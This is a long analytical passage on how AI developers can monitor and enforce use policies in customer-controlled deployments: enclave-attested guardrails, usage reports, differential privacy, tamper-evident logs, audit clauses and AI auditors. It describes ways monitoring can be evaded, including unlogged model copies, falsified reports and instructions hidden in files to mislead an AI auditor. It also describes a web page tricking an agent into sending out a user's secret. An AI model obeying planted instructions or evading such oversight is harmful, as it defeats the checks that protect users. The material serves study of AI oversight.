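Proof that a guardrail ran is only as useful as the guardrail is effective. Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier and one of the guardrails tested, caught 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of its flags were wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. They add that users can verify only a public guardrail, which a malicious operator can study for weaknesses. A model developer checking on a customer could keep its filter secret, since it already knows what measurement to expect, but a defence ministry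 may object to running code it can't inspect.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to each action an agent takes. The software turns a user's request into a manifest, which lists the regulations that apply, the tools the agent should call and in what order, and the system operations it may perform. A monitor inside the enclave compares every action with the manifest and blocks anything that doesn't match. A language model judges compliance with the regulations, which include the EU's data protection law. The system records each action and verdict so that regulators can check them.

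KNOX is designed to defend against attackers who plant instructions in web pages or other outside material. It offers less protection against a user with a forbidden aim, because the manifest comes from the user's own request. A request to profile activists would produce a manifest that allows the necessary searches, so only the regulatory check could block it. A developer could add its acceptable-use policy to the judge's rules, but the judge would still have to infer what the profiles were for.

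Before any user's data leaves the enclave for an outside service or the provider, Shiina and colleagues' system records the contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. A filter that sends warnings to a developer could use the same mechanism to show the customer exactly what it sent.

| Work | What ran inside enclaves | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Agent and guardrail program; the language models ran elsewhere | 34% more delay on average; 18.5 times the hourly machine cost |
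| Duddu and colleagues | Agent, its models and the monitor | Under 1% for the attestations |
| Shiina and colleagues | Agent, model and log | 0.44% more time per task than without the log |
| Asad and Grunseid | Language models, with no added guardrail | About 1–3% less throughput when well configured; 30–40% less with standard software |

These figures measure different things. Shiina and colleagues compared two systems that both ran in enclaves, so their result doesn't show how much an enclave slows a system. Asad and Grunseid measured that slowdown by running the same models on the same machine with its confidential mode on and off. They traced the 30–40 percent losses to avoidable software settings. They did not measure enclave startup time or test whether the enclave's protection holds. Still, speed no longer looks like a good reason to leave a filter unsealed.

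### Flags with no one to sort them

Suppose a customer's staff send 10 million prompts, of which 100 break the policy. The filter catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other prompts. That would be a very good filter. By comparison, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe content in tests by Jin and colleagues.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 violations among 10 million prompts. It also flags 0.1 percent of the remaining prompts, or about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 marks a real violation. If each flag takes five minutes to review, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all. A developer can assign staff to this on its own service. In a customer-controlled environment, the developer's staff cannot read the prompts, so the flags go unreviewed unless the customer reviews them.

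The developer could set the filter to block everything it flags. That would stop the 95 violations but also refuse one legitimate prompt in 1,000, which many customers might accept. But the false flags would be concentrated among staff whose proper work resembles misuse, such as the CDC's disease specialists or a bank's security testers, and those people might find the model unusable.

A second, slower classifier could reduce the number of flags, as in OpenAI's two-stage method. If it kept 95 percent of the true flags and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 real violations and 100 false alarms would remain, which one person could review in two days. These rates are possible only if a closer reading of the text can distinguish violations from false alarms, and for many prohibited uses it can't.

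A conference organiser might ask a model to list everyone who attended three meetings and find out where each of them works. A police officer might make the same request, with or without a warrant. An intelligence analyst might have authority to make it about foreign agents but not about Americans. Whether the request is acceptable depends on the user's job, the nationality of the people on the list, the approval on file and what happens to the answer, and a model could interpret the request correctly without having any of this information.

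The software could require users to enter a case number or state their legal authority with each request. The customer would also supply this information, so a filter relying on it would stop only users who answered truthfully. The requirement could still help later, because a false entry would leave a record for an auditor to find.

A filter has more evidence when it can examine many requests together, which is why Anthropic introduced retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another method, Private Safety Processing, which automatically reviews related interactions. Early customers were testing it in August 2026. The content stays on the customer's systems or under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Customers can investigate an alert using their own records and may share context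 with OpenAI to appeal.

This restores some of the ability to spot patterns that a developer loses when it keeps no prompts. But the customer still has to supply information about purpose and authority, and an air-gapped system could not send OpenAI the signal.

### OpenAI's safety stack and Claude Gov

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's account of the deal, describes a "safety stack", a set of safeguards around the models that the company runs and updates. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). OpenAI promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will stay involved. The company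 says these measures will let it "independently verify" that the military does not cross OpenAI's red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

If the arrangement works as described, it avoids the main weaknesses of Claude Gov's safeguards. OpenAI could improve a classifier when it found a gap. Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic never saw the scores it recorded. Cleared staff may matter more than the classifiers, since they could ask an analyst about the purpose of a request and the authority for it.

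However, this account comes from OpenAI, which published it to defend a disputed deal. The account leaves out whether the classifiers can block a request and who reads the flags. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later published. His remark is not strong evidence either, because he was criticising a rival on the day it won the contract.

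OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need the model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that has to keep working when its communications fail, but less so for one with a dependable network link.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published in September 2026, drew on contract papers that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One version of the contract, P00003, defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, said this probably meant the model had few or no safeguards.

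The phrase could also describe a model that rarely refuses but runs behind separate filters. The CDC's experience shows why an agency might want that setup for lawful work. Enforcement would then depend much more on the filters and on who controls them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appears to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

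The documents leave some room for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. Another document, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003, which expanded a 2025 prototype deal. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the disputed phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer, and days later said the document was not the final version.

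OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the department evidently wanted it at some stage. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading as the one containing the phrase, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. When The Intercept published its report, the Pentagon's lawyer had promised to provide the correct version of P00003 but had not said when.

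## Usage reports that leave out prompts and outputs

Refusals and filters can stop some forbidden uses on a machine the developer can't see, but the developer still doesn't learn what happened there. A usage report can provide some of that information by recording how much and in what way a customer used a model, without the text of any prompt or output. Many customers that would never share their conversations already send their software suppliers similar reports for billing. But such a report usually reveals even less about a user's purpose than the text would.

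### What each field could reveal

The software that runs a model can record everything in this table without storing any text. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies use to measure text.

| Field | Misuse it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Bulk work, such as profiling thousands of people; resale of access | A short question with dangerous consequences |
| Active accounts | Stolen or shared logins | Who is behind an account, especially an integrator's |
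| Times of use | Automated use around the clock; sudden activity after months of quiet | Misuse during office hours |
| Model version | An old release with a known flaw | What anyone did with the model |
| Tools called | Mass web searches or database lookups | Searches that people run themselves and paste in |
| Refusals | Someone trying many wordings of a forbidden request | Forbidden requests that the model accepted |
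| Classifier counts | A rise in prompts on a dangerous subject | Anything the classifier doesn't recognise; whether the user had authority |

The fields are more useful together. Suppose the security consultancy's analyst profiles 2,000 environmental activists. The report would show one account making thousands of web searches at a regular pace, with a summary of similar length after each batch. A developer could reasonably ask about that. But a recruiter checking 2,000 job applicants would leave almost the same record, and an analyst who profiled only five activists would not stand out.

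A report must list accounts separately to be useful for enforcement, because a company-wide total can hide one heavy user among thousands of ordinary ones. The customer can replace employees' names with random codes, provided each code stays the same from month to month. The developer could then ask about account 4172 without knowing whose it is.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud company could probably use billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware to recognise certain kinds of work, such as training a frontier model, and to measure the computing power involved. The company would need access to the customer's code and data to establish finer details, such as what data went into the training. Most acceptable-use rules depend on details at least that fine.

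### Records that offline software keeps for billing

Microsoft lets some customers run its speech, translation and document-reading services in "disconnected containers", software packages that work without an internet connection. Microsoft says the connected versions send usage information to its cloud for billing. A disconnected container instead writes usage records to storage that the customer provides. The customer can use these records to produce a report for one month or for the whole period, but the report gives only the name of each meter and a quantity. It could show that the amount of translation doubled in March, but not who used the service or what they translated.

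Microsoft checks customers mainly before it delivers the container. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they will use the container for, and Microsoft accepts only strategic customers or partners with a good reason to work offline. Accepted customers buy a plan for a calendar year and pay the full price upfront, so Microsoft is paid even if it never receives a usage record.

Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, relies on usage records from customers without an internet connection. Its *Offline usage reporting* says these customers must run a separate "usage container" that collects events from the transcription software, and must email the collected data to the company by the last working day of each month. The data covers the stages of each transcription job but includes no audio or transcripts. The container deletes its data after 90 days.

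Customers must not alter the file, and if Speechmatics finds a change, it asks for a new export. The file's header names HS512, a standard method that computes a check value from the data and a secret key. If someone edits the data without the key, the check fails. But the software that computes the value needs the key, so if it runs on the customer's machine, a skilled administrator may be able to extract the key.

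Reducto, which sells document-processing software, has a similar export for billing. The customer must first turn on storage of usage data, and can choose to have the records deleted after they are exported.

These products do much narrower work than a frontier model, and their suppliers collect records mainly to bill customers. A developer could use the same channel for enforcement by adding refusals, tool calls and classifier counts to the monthly file. The contract would need to set a deadline for sending the file and a penalty for missing it. The developer would be asking for far less than Cohere's right to process a client's inputs, and a customer could comply even from a closed network.

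### Summaries that a model writes

Counts reveal little about the subject of a conversation. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced as a way to study use without having people read the chats, was an early attempt to report subjects as well. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
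2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

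Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose subjects they already knew. It assigned 94 percent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a customer could afford to run something similar.

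Clio helped Anthropic find a spam operation that no single conversation would have revealed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but the accounts were coordinated, and investigators removed them. To act on such findings, however, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In a customer-controlled environment, the customer would have to do that tracing.

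Clio is also not useful for catching a single case of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues, because it finds patterns across many conversations. It needs conversations to analyse, and the 2024 safety runs left out certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A text-free report would be most useful for customers like these.

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on public chats first, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research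 on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that when a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing is wrong. A developer that used such a question in a usage report could accuse a customer of violations that never happened.

Clio's privacy protections are also only heuristics. Using a local copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65 percent of the artificial chats they targeted.

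Google Cloud uses automated software to turn the logs it keeps for its own frontier models into "anonymized shingles", which seems to be a simpler technique than Clio's. In text analysis, shingles are short, overlapping runs of words, and comparing them is a standard way to find near-copies. This should work well for detecting hundreds of accounts that send the same scam template. Clio can also group requests that say the same thing in different words, which comparing shingles would probably miss.

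### Differential privacy and a worked count

Differential privacy replaces rules of thumb with a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

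Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here Pr means probability. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one extra record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that record was in the data.

Suppose a customer reports how many of its users triggered a bioweapons classifier in a month. Each user adds at most one to the count, however many flags they caused. Before sending the count, the software adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the noise has a scale of 1/ε, changing the true count by one changes the likelihood of any reported value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

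At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14. If the developer decides to investigate whenever the reported number exceeds 30, it gets these results:

| Users actually flagged | Range of 95% of reported numbers | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to 30 | 2.5% |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 270 to 330 | Almost 100% |

The developer could barely tell three flagged users from none, but it would easily detect 300. A weaker privacy guarantee makes the report more useful. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 1.4, and the developer could investigate any reported count above 3. It would then have a false alarm in 2.5 percent of months with no flagged users and would detect three flagged users about half the time.

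Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. A user who appears in twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 has protection of only ε = 1.2 over the year.

The three users hidden by the added noise may be the ones the developer most needs to know about. A spam network involves many accounts, but one person with the right training could misuse a model to work on a pathogen. Differential privacy makes the reported result almost the same whether or not that person is in the data, so it suits reports about widespread misuse but is nearly useless for finding an individual.

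### Private summaries from Google

Liu and colleagues built Urania, a version of the Clio approach with differential privacy throughout. It adds noise when choosing cluster centres and estimating cluster sizes. In each sufficiently large cluster, a model picks keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania then adds noise to the keyword totals, and another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, without access to any conversation.

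The researchers compared Urania with a simplified Clio on the same public chats. With the noise turned off, Urania covered about 91 percent of the topics that the simplified Clio found. Coverage was 72 percent at the weakest privacy setting and only 8 percent at the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result almost 150 times more likely. An AI evaluator preferred the private summaries in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but this is weak evidence that either kind is good, since both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when rated separately.

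A much larger dataset helps. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations involving image generation, with no one reading the prompts or looking at the images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained roughly 800 clusters, after dropping any with fewer than 50 conversations. The clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations, so moderate noise did little damage. Random sampling probably helped too, since any given conversation was unlikely to be in the sample.

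Most customer-controlled deployments are far smaller. A bank with 10,000 conversations a month, spread evenly over 800 topics, would have about 12 per topic. At ε = 0.04, the noise added to each count would have a standard deviation of 35, which is larger than the count itself. The bank could report on a few broad topics instead, but those counts would reveal less about misuse.

Urania protects the published summary, but whoever runs it still handles the raw conversations. Google has addressed that by combining differential privacy with enclaves. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's system studies what people record with Recorder, a transcription app on Pixel phones. If a user opts in, their phone encrypts some of their transcripts and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows. A key service inside an enclave releases the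 decryption keys only to those steps, which also run in enclaves. The steps use a small language model to assign each transcript to a topic, then count the topics and add noise. Google receives only the noisy totals. Its published example used an ε of 1.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. Google publishes the code and records the approved software in a public log, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. The privacy guarantee holds whatever question the analyst asks, because the system adds noise after the language model has answered. However, the guarantee currently covers a single upload, so a person whose phone uploads more than once in the period gets less protection.

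A developer could adapt this design by adding counting software to the sealed package that runs the model and its filter. The customer could inspect the counting code and confirm that no text leaves, and the developer could confirm that the totals came from the approved software. But the software can count only what reaches it. Cheu and colleagues note that their key service does not prevent an operator from adding invented inputs. It also does not prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of programs or the length of encrypted files.

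To hide any one user's contribution to a total, such as a token count, the software must cap it and scale the noise to the cap. If each user can add up to 100,000 tokens, noise at ε = 0.1 has a scale of a million tokens. A lower cap reduces the noise but undercounts the heaviest users. Google's system can set the cap automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of contributions. That is sensible for learning how people typically use an app, but a developer looking for someone compiling thousands of profiles would lose much of the evidence.

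The most relevant later work concerns classifiers on phones. Android's SafetyCore service helps detect unwanted content on the device, so Google cannot see what triggered a warning. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how to measure the performance of such classifiers across many phones. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages together while they are still encrypted. Small groups of phones then help decrypt only the total, which includes added noise. The process also runs in an enclave, but the encryption protects individual data even if the enclave fails, which matters because researchers keep finding flaws in enclaves. A developer could use a similar method to learn that a filter was flagging too much across its customers' sites, without learning which customer had the problem.

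### Omitted systems and altered logs

All of these methods depend on the reporting software running on every machine that runs the model. Administrators must point each Speechmatics transcription container at a usage container when it starts. If they forget this on one server, the monthly file will look normal but leave out that server's work. Events can also be lost when a transcription container shuts down, because it tries to deliver its remaining events for up to a minute and then discards any it couldn't deliver.

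Developers can make the same mistake on their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A report of classifier flags would have shown zero for that traffic whether or not the chats were harmless. Reports should therefore give the number of prompts the classifier checked as well as the number it flagged, so that the developer can compare the number checked with the model's total traffic.

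If the weights are sealed, the developer can also check the reports against the number of enclaves that have received the decryption key from its key service, since each enclave should appear in a report. If the weights are unprotected, the developer has no such record, and the customer can start another copy without the developer knowing. The customer can also falsify a report. Ansari lists lying about which model is running among the threats from a deployer, so even the version field is reliable only if an attestation backs it.

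Altering an existing log is easier to detect. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the one before. Suppose an administrator deletes entry 500 to hide an embarrassing flag. Entry 501 still contains the deleted entry's hash, which doesn't match entry 499. Correcting entry 501 changes its own hash, which breaks the link to entry 502, so the administrator would have to rewrite every later entry as well.

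A computer can rebuild the whole hash chain in moments, so the log also needs a signature the administrator can't forge. The signing key could stay inside an enclave, where software signs the latest hash at regular intervals. The customer would then send each signed hash to the developer, or carry it out by hand from an air-gapped network. The hash is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the entries. If an auditor later checks the log, a rebuilt chain won't match the hashes the developer already holds. Entries written since the developer received the last hash can still be altered, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

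An administrator might instead restore the whole machine from an old backup, which would erase the recent log. Cheu and colleagues address a similar threat by storing the record of past data use with the decryption keys, so that resetting the record also destroys the keys. A sealed model could use the same design, so that erasing its log would make the model unusable.

Signatures and hash chains cannot reveal activity that the software never logged. If the customer runs a second copy of the model with logging switched off, the first copy's log will still pass every check, because its entries are genuine and in order and contain no record of the second copy.

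### When categories are vague or volume is secret

Even a complete and honest report may describe misuse too vaguely for anyone to recognise it. The consultancy's profiles of activists might appear under "research and summarise public information", along with thousands of ordinary tasks. More specific categories would help, but they could also expose the customer's confidential work. Anthropic's privacy rules for outside researchers treat revealing a recognisable company's unannounced product plans as a harm, even if no individual is affected. A bank would worry for the same reason about a category called "analyse the takeover of a rival".

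For some customers, the totals are sensitive too. A sudden rise in translation from one language could reveal an intelligence operation, and the hours of use could suggest where its staff are. Differential privacy for individual users doesn't solve this, because noise with a standard deviation of 14 can hide one analyst's usage but not a jump from 10,000 requests to 50,000. Noise large enough to hide that jump would make the report worthless.

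Such a customer could report late, or in broad ranges. A prepaid plan like Microsoft's reveals even less, since the supplier needs to know only how much the customer bought. The customer could also agree to have software in an enclave sign a yes-or-no statement each quarter on whether the number of flagged requests stayed below an agreed limit. On Claude Gov, for example, that number might have come from the risk scores that Anthropic could not read. If the answer were no, Anthropic would know that something might be wrong, but it would need the government to open its records to find out what.

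## Audit rights and inspection

An audit right lets a developer, or someone it appoints, examine a customer's records and systems. An audit could answer questions that a usage report leaves open, such as whether an account making thousands of web searches belongs to a recruiter or to someone profiling activists. Business software suppliers have long used such rights, mainly to check that customers have paid for everything they use. Checking what customers do with a model is much more intrusive, because the inspector has to read their work.

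### What an audit clause has to settle

Oracle's and Microsoft's standard agreements show how software suppliers usually write audit clauses. Both companies can start an audit without suspecting a violation. Oracle gives 45 days' written notice. The customer must cooperate at its own expense, which can include running Oracle's measurement tools on its servers, and has 30 days to fix any licence shortfall, usually by paying. Microsoft gives 30 days' notice and sends an independent auditor who is bound by confidentiality. Microsoft pays the auditor unless unlicensed use reaches 5 percent, in which case the customer covers the cost and buys the missing licences at 125 percent of the normal price.

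An audit of purpose would need different terms on almost every point:

| Term | Typical audit of payment | Suitable audit of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Supplier's choice | Random checks, plus inspection after a specific warning |
| Notice | 30 to 45 days | A few days, with an immediate duty to preserve records |
| Scope | Installations, users and quantities | Prompts, outputs, approvals and who received the work |
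| Inspector | Supplier or an accounting firm | Someone the customer will allow to read confidential work |
| Copying | Measurements and licence records | A written finding; disputed records stay sealed with the customer or a third party |
| Cost | Supplier, unless the shortfall is large | Developer, unless the audit finds a serious violation |
| Refusal | Breach of contract | Right to suspend or not renew, without first proving misuse |

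If a customer deletes prompts after 30 days and is given 45 days' notice of an inspection, every prompt stored when notice was given will be gone before the inspector arrives. The contract therefore also has to require the customer to keep records, and if the customer retains nothing, the inspector will have almost nothing to examine.

A developer also has fewer options when a customer refuses an audit. A supplier refused a payment audit can estimate what it is owed and sue for the money, but a developer can't use an estimate to establish whether a customer profiled activists. The contract should therefore allow the developer to cut off supply if the customer refuses an audit, although a customer that already holds the weights may keep running them.

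Some licences for self-hosted models contain no audit right, including Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026. Under these terms, customers must report data such as the number of images they generate, and the company may require them to run tracking software. Customers must also either filter for unlawful content or review images before distributing them, and must delete a model if the company tells them to. But the terms give the company no way to check that a filter works or that anyone reviews the images.

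Black Forest Labs uses the image count for billing. Its *Overview & Pricing*, updated in September 2025, sets a fee of $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image after that. A customer that reports 100,000 images but makes 150,000 underpays by $500. An auditor could discover this from the server's records without opening any images. To find out whether any of the images were fake nudes of real people, the auditor would have to look at them and might also need evidence of whether those people had consented.

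### How many records an inspector has to read

An inspector can rarely read everything, so most audits of what a model is used for would rely on a sample. Such random checks are uncommon in AI governance. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that neither the US executive order on AI then in force nor the EU's proposed AI Act had developed practical ways to carry them out.

Suppose a share f of records break the policy and the inspector draws n records at random. Each draw misses a violation with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

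1 − (1 − f)^n

If one record in 10,000 breaks the policy, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including a violation, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation requires a sample of about 3/f records, where f is the fraction of records that break the policy.

One inspector spending five minutes on each record would take 2,500 hours to read 30,000 records, which is more than a year of full-time work. In the earlier filter example, the customer had 100 violations among 10 million prompts, or one in 100,000. The inspector would need to read about 300,000 of that customer's records, which would take about 12 years.

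These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, f is effectively halved, and the chance of detecting a violation in 30,000 records falls from 95 to 78 percent. For rules about consent or authority, the reviewer may recognise far fewer than half from the text alone.

A clean result also doesn't rule out violations. Finding none in 30,000 records suggests that they make up less than about one record in 10,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 violations in 10 million records.

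Sampling from flagged records is much more efficient. In the earlier example, the filter produced about 10,100 flags, of which 95 were real violations. An inspector who drew about 320 of those flags at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one real violation, and reading them would take about 27 hours. But this method can't find violations that the filter missed, so an inspector should also draw some unflagged records.

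The customer must not choose the sample. To prevent this, the customer can send the developer a signed hash of the whole log before the developer picks record numbers at random. The customer then can't remove an incriminating record undetected after learning which ones were picked. Any estimate based on the sample still depends on the log being complete.

### People who could carry out the inspection

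The developer's own staff know the policy best and have seen how people disguise misuse on its service, but they are also the inspectors a customer has most reason to refuse. A bank may owe its clients confidentiality, and a software company may compete with the developer whose staff would read its prompts. A developer can start with evidence it already holds, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it investigated an Israeli military customer without reading the customer's content. This only works if the developer provides services that leave such evidence.

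An independent firm can promise to tell the developer only whether it found a violation. That makes access easier to negotiate, especially if the firm already audits the customer's security. However, an accounting firm that can count licences may not recognise an attempt to enhance a pathogen. A firm that depends on the customer for other work has a reason to accept doubtful explanations, but the customer may see a firm that the developer chooses and pays as the developer's agent. The developer and customer could choose the firm together and agree in advance on the questions it will answer.

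On a classified network, the inspector needs a security clearance. A developer can use cleared employees, as OpenAI has promised to do for the Pentagon, and they could question an analyst in person about a request's purpose. But the government grants their clearances and controls what they can see. They also can't share classified details with managers who lack clearance, so an employee might conclude that an agency had broken the policy but be unable to explain why to the people who decide whether to end the contract. The contract would have to specify an unclassified finding that the employee may report, such as "violation found" or "access refused", and a cleared official outside the agency who can hear the classified details.

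### Software that inspects records inside an enclave

If the customer won't let any person read its records, software could read them instead. The customer would load its log into an enclave, where a program both sides had approved would examine it and release only the result.

*Attestable Audits* describes a related design for testing a model that the auditor can't see. The auditor encrypts the test questions too, so the model's owner can't study them beforehand. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox to stop the model or test code from interfering with the surrounding software. It then releases one combined score, and a signed attestation ties that score to fingerprints of the exact model, test program and questions. A public log holds the attestation, so users can later check that they are using the tested model.

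The researchers ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small Meta model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The Amazon enclave they used had no GPU. It handled 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its measurements for a CPU without an enclave. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from the lack of a GPU. Compression also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent.

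An inspection of a customer instead of a model would use the customer's records in place of the test questions and the developer's classifier in place of the model. If it sampled 30,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, one machine running at the prototype's speed would need about six months to process them, while the graphics processor would need less than two days. The later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that a graphics processor with its own confidential mode could come close to the faster speed.

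A few organisations have tried confidential testing outside the laboratory. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. This pilot also evaluated the safety of a model rather than how a customer used one.

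An inspector checking what a model is used for has to follow up leads, which a fixed test does not allow. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that can do this. It runs in an enclave and searches private files that their owner makes available. An outside party sends it questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor also writes a full explanation, encrypted so that only the owner can read it and use it to dispute a finding, in court if necessary.

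The design limits how much the questioner can learn. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer carries at most two bits of information. A session of 40 questions can therefore reveal no more than 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. But a single answer can still reveal something sensitive, such as whether a bank plans to buy its largest rival, so a customer would want to approve the subjects of questions as well as their number. Information would also accumulate over repeated sessions. Shiina and colleagues consider this problem unsolved in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, where each automated review sends only a small signal.

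Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code implemented what the paper described. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a different paper chosen at random, the system correctly rejected every match. Three other questions required broader judgements about the code, such as whether it seemed complete. Swapping the papers should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Deciding whether a prompt breaks an acceptable-use policy often requires this broader kind of judgement, so a developer should be wary of ending a contract because of a single "true" answer.

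Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. The experiment only simulated the enclave, and the auditor sent file contents to Google's Gemini model outside it. An inspector of bank or military records would have to run the model inside the enclave as well.

The owner of the files can try to fool the auditor by hiding instructions in them, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron's system can't reliably prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of every file the auditor reads, so a successful trick leaves evidence. The problem would probably be worse with AI usage logs, because they already contain text that people wrote to manipulate a model, and any employee could add an instruction to the auditor by typing it as a prompt.

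Software can also investigate a single incident. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outsider. The user gave the service provider a summary of the incident but not the secret. An investigating agent inside the enclave then read the saved conversation and reported the cause without revealing the secret. A developer with a specific allegation could use a similar process if the customer agreed to run it.

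None of these systems can show whether the customer has handed over all its records. In Rowstron's system, the owner of the files gives the auditor a list of their fingerprints at the start, and the auditor checks each file it reads against that list. This exposes changes made during the audit but not files removed before it. The signed hashes of a tamper-evident log would expose such removals, but not a second copy of the model running without a log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a possible remedy called compute accounting. Chips would issue receipts for the work they do, and the owner could combine the receipts to show what the chips had not done. Gaps in a customer's receipts would suggest unlogged work. This would help only if the developer knew about every chip the customer could use.

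### Spyware makers and their customers' logs

Companies that sell spyware to governments face a similar problem, because their customers use the product in secret. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the phone-hacking program Pegasus, says it can't see whom its customers target. It says its contracts let it examine a customer's logs after an allegation of misuse, and that it can suspend customers that don't cooperate.

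Documents unsealed in 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO showed that NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse, so its controls had some effect. But outsiders can't tell how many abuses it missed, because NSO doesn't publish the logs. WhatsApp also argued that NSO was more involved than it claimed, because a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO replied that only its customers operate Pegasus and that its staff have no access to the information collected.

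In early 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people, including Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, that someone had targeted them with software from Paragon, another Israeli spyware company. Paragon said it offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and ended its Italian contracts when they declined.

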